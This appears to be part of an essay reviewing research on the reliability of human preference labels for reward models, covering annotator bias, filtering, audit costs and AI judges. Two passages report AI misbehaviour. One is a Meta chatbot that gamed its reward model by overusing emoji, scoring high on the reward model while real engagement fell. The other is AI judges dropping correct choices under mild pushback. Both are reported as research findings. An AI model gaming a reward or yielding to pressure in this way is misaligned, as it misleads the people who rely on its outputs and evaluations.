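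So a developer needs a reference point from outside the labels. Ferrara and colleagues suggest using a small set of judgements from people known to be unbiased, or setting a target. In their main experiments, they assume that the language model had the right amount of the attribute before preference training. They call this choice normative.

Their results show how well the model works once somebody has made that choice. They added signatures to AI responses and simulated annotators who favoured names associated with women. Ordinary direct preference optimisation raised the share of women's names from about 50% to 96%, while their method kept it between 49% and 55%. A method that protects groups of annotators who disagree barely helped, because a bias that every group shares doesn't cause disagreement between them.

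With labels from real annotators in MultiPref, ordinary training made a small model's answers 96 tokens longer, and the adjustment removed about half of the increase. Whether that was an improvement depends on how much of the extra length was useful, which the labels can't show.

Joint estimation therefore works well against careless or unusual annotators, but for shared errors it needs a validity check to supply the missing information. Joint estimation can also help with the checking. In Ferrara and colleagues' simulations, the estimated annotator biases correlated at 0.95 or more with the true ones, so a developer could use such estimates to find unusual annotators during labelling. *JABER* (2026) allows for shared bias in quality control. When several judges agree, it allows for both possibilities, that they are right or that they share a bias, and chooses a more informative check to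 distinguish them.

### Do the errors average out?

Another objection is that developers don't need each label to be valid. Ansolabehere and colleagues found stable attitudes by averaging many unstable answers, and a reward model also averages over many labels.

An experiment at Meta supports this. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how the company trained chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Three annotators judged which of two responses was more engaging. The researchers then trained reward models on different selections of these labels and tested each on two sets of pairs:

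| Training labels | Accuracy on one random label per pair | Accuracy on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None of these labels | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All three labels for every pair | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label for every pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Removing disputed pairs made a large difference in the test data but almost none in the training data, because the improvement from training was hardly visible when measured against single labels. This suggests that a developer who can afford only a few repeated judgements should collect them for the test set.

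Unanimous annotators can still share a bias, which would then be in both the training and test labels. Nie and colleagues also caution that engagement is subjective and that factual tasks may need stricter standards.

Meta had millions of users, so it could check its labels against engagement. In seven of eight week-long trials, the new chatbot increased engagement over the existing one. But for version 12, a reward model gave the new chatbot a win rate above 70% while engagement fell. The chatbot was using far too many emoji. Meta then changed the annotation guidelines and the mix of training data, and later versions used fewer emoji. Checking after aggregation worked here, but only after users had received the faulty version.

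### What else could the money buy?

Every repeated judgement costs as much as a new one. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that light checks are cheap. In their example, five annotators each judge 2,000 items at 50 cents per judgement, for a total of $5,000. Repeating 5% of the items adds $250. They estimate that their most thorough programme, which includes interviews and comparisons between groups, would add 50% or more to the cost.

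Adding new labels reduces random error slowly and does not reduce a shared bias. The standard error shrinks by about 2.4% with 5% more labels, and by about 9.5% with 22% more, the size of the imagined audit.

A rough calculation shows when the audit is the better purchase. Take the average squared error of an estimated reward gap, which is the squared bias plus the squared standard error. With 100 relevant labels the standard error is about 0.2, so 22% more labels lower the squared error by 0.007. An audit that finds and fixes a bias of 0.8 lowers it by 0.64. The break-even chance that the audit succeeds is the first number divided by the second:

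| Size of the bias | Break-even chance with 100 labels | Break-even chance with 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 72% | 0.7% |

More labels are probably the better choice for a small dataset with only a slight bias, but checks are worth buying for a large dataset even if they rarely find a problem. The calculation somewhat overstates the value of checks because it leaves out the cost of repair, which would require the company to rewrite the question and collect some of the labels again.

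A developer who can afford only one check should usually start with interviews, which are cheap and can reveal a common misreading. The lightest programme that Ghafouri and colleagues propose consists only of repeated items, which don't reveal a misreading that annotators apply every time.

### Who disappears when a developer filters?

If the checks show that some annotators often change their answers, the simplest response is to remove those annotators, but this also changes whose views count.

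Guessing shrinks a lead but doesn't reverse it. So if removing inconsistent people reverses a result, and chance isn't the reason, those people were leaning one way, perhaps because of a shared bias or a mild preference.

Imagine 100 annotators who all understand the question and answer carefully. Seventy mildly prefer response A and choose it 70% of the time. Thirty firmly prefer B and choose it 90% of the time. A therefore wins 52% of the choices. When asked again, the mild group repeats 58% of its choices and the firm group repeats 82%. If the company keeps only annotators who repeat at least 70% of their choices, it drops all 70 mild annotators, and B wins 90% of the remaining choices.

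PluriHarms may contain something like this, since the less consistent half of its annotators rated harm 13 points lower than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, sex, income, politics and personality explained almost none of the differences in consistency. A filter would therefore not have singled out one demographic group, but it would have removed lenient people, which is what matters in a dataset about harm. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that 18.6% of verdicts changed after filtering, but these changes could be corrections or new errors.

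Filtering by agreement has the opposite weakness. *ARTICLE* (2024) warns that removing annotators who disagree with the others can silence minority views, for example when people from two warring countries judge texts about the war. It recommends judging each annotator by how consistent their own answers are. This protects a minority with firm views but can silence a majority with weak preferences, as the example of the 100 annotators shows.

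Filtering the material can have similar effects. One dataset builder interviewed for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) described a quality filter that removed text in African-American and Hispanic-American vernacular because it wasn't "perfect English".

Removing people for how they worked is easier to defend. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports removing more than 350 annotators from Community Alignment because they failed several checks. The checks looked for problems such as failed attention tests, copied explanations and answers apparently written by AI. These are evidence that someone wasn't doing the task, whatever their preferences.

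### Do screened labels train better models?

Ghafouri and colleagues leave this question open. Several experiments come close to answering it, but none screened labels by asking the same annotators again.

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning four preference datasets and trained language models on the results. The best method removed a pair if most of six existing reward models ranked its two answers in the opposite order from the label. This raised the average score of the trained model's answers from 6.00 to 7.29 on HH-RLHF and from 6.32 to 8.48 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Reversing the suspect labels instead of removing the pairs gave 7.01 on HH-RLHF but only 3.18 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

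When the researchers read 50 of the suspect pairs from HelpSteer2, many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question. People have little basis for preferring either response to such prompts, so reversing the labels wouldn't have fixed these pairs. This supports Ghafouri and colleagues' claim that different failures need different remedies.

The scores are weaker evidence that cleaning helps people, because they came from another reward model, which may favor the same responses as the six used for the cleaning. Yeh and Li acknowledge that nobody knows which of the original labels were wrong. The gains also varied, and on HelpSteer2 the same cleaning lowered the score for three of the five language models they tried.

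Huang and colleagues tested joint estimation directly. They trained Llama-3-8B on MultiPref's helpfulness labels, and AI judges compared its answers with those of older GPT-4 models:

| Treatment of the labels | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Win rate on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Simple vote | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Simple vote, least confident labels removed | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Simple vote, disputed pairs given less weight | 35.8% | 42.5% |
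| Joint estimation | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Joint estimation, disputed pairs given less weight | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Giving disputed pairs less weight did little on its own, and most of the gain came from joint estimation. But joint estimation also classed 29% of pairs as ties and dropped them from training, compared with 12% under a simple vote, so part of the gain may come from leaving out close calls.

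HelpSteer2 gives another reason to doubt that the gains came mainly from finding reliable people. Its public data don't identify the annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of annotations as if it were a person. Llama's adjusted win rate still rose by 3.0 points, slightly more than the 2.8 points on MultiPref, where the researchers knew who had given each label. The positions may differ systematically, as the researchers argue, but that wouldn't show that they had found reliable people.

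An experiment could answer this question by giving three approaches the same budget. One group of reward models would get extra labels, another would get labels screened by repeated judgements, and a third would get labels collected by asking annotators a better question. The researchers would then need to measure whether the resulting answers helped people.

### Filter, weight, redesign or keep every answer?

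Weighting is gentler than filtering, but it still takes influence away from people with mild preferences.

Redesigning the task deals with the cause of invalid labels. Nie and colleagues filtered out pairs whose responses differed too much in length or number of emoji before Meta's annotators saw them, so that the reward model couldn't learn to rely on these features. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest splitting vague criteria like "quality" into accuracy, completeness and clarity. Redesign can't fix labels that a company has already collected, and it can change what the labels measure, since someone asked only about accuracy will no longer report that a reply was cold.

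A developer can also train on the share of annotators who chose each response. This preserves minority preferences, but it makes guessing more harmful. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A and 40% guess at random. On average, A gets 80% of the labels. A majority vote correctly picks A, but training on the shares treats 20% of annotators as preferring B when none do. Researchers who want to preserve disagreement therefore have more reason than most to check whether the disagreement is real.

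The right choice depends on why the developer asked. Coyne works out what each role implies for aggregation, and this suggests how to treat annotators who keep changing their answers:

| Role | Inconsistent annotators | What to train on |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Retrain or remove them | One verdict per pair, which the developers can overrule |
| Evidence about facts | Give them less weight | One verdict per pair |
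| Evidence about a community | Keep them, and estimate how many are guessing | The share of people who chose each response |
| Authority | Keep them, and let them abstain | The result of a fair procedure, often a majority vote |

Combining labels into a single verdict makes sense for questions of fact because of a result by the Marquis de Condorcet. If 11 people are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 75% of the time. That advantage disappears if they all rely on the same misleading cue. When labels carry authority, as votes do, Coyne treats majority rule only as a starting point, since fairness may require giving some groups extra weight. A company can't give some voters less weight just because they were hesitant.

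If annotators misread the question, the developer should rewrite it in every one of these roles.

### Do human labels still matter?

Ghafouri and colleagues also consider the objection that human preference labels are becoming less important as developers turn to verifiable rewards and AI judges. They accept that this shift may continue, but argue that safety training, personalisation and evaluation still depend on human judgement.

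Recent projects support both sides. Meta used the preferences of trained annotators as its primary reward signal because its data on user behaviour were too noisy. By contrast, *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used AI judges to build its preference pairs. Its researchers rebuilt the dataset with different judges, and 91.7% of the pairs kept the same preferred answer while 1.2% reversed. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test for reward models, also took its labels from AI judges, but people then verified them. This approach uses fewer human judgements, but each one matters more.

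A model trained on AI labels can score higher than one trained on the human labels they imitate. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a very small language model to label HH-RLHF and kept only the 30% of labels the model was most confident about. A larger model trained on these labels scored 67.7 on the study's main measure, compared with 64.4 for one trained on the human labels. Training on all of the small model's labels gave 65.9, so more than half of the advantage came from leaving out uncertain cases. The measure relies on another reward model, so the result doesn't show that people would like the answers more.

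Ghafouri and colleagues argue that an AI judge's high agreement with humans would be meaningless if the humans answered without real preferences. This is true when people and the judge share a bias. If both favour longer answers, for example, they will agree often even though neither is measuring usefulness. But the argument fails if people are guessing, because no judge can match coin tosses more than half the time in the long run.

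AI judges also often abandon their choices under mild pressure. When Wu correctly named the response a judge had chosen but pushed mildly against it, judges gave way at a median rate of 91.4% across 13 models. Nobody argues with a judge during ordinary labelling, so this doesn't show that its first choice was wrong. The result is more worrying where judges see one another's opinions or discuss the responses before deciding.

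If an AI judge misinterprets the question, the error affects the whole dataset, and collecting more labels from the same judge won't reduce it. But an AI judge is much cheaper to check than human annotators. A developer can repeat, reword and reverse thousands of comparisons in an afternoon, then spend the money saved on testing whether the preferred answers help people.
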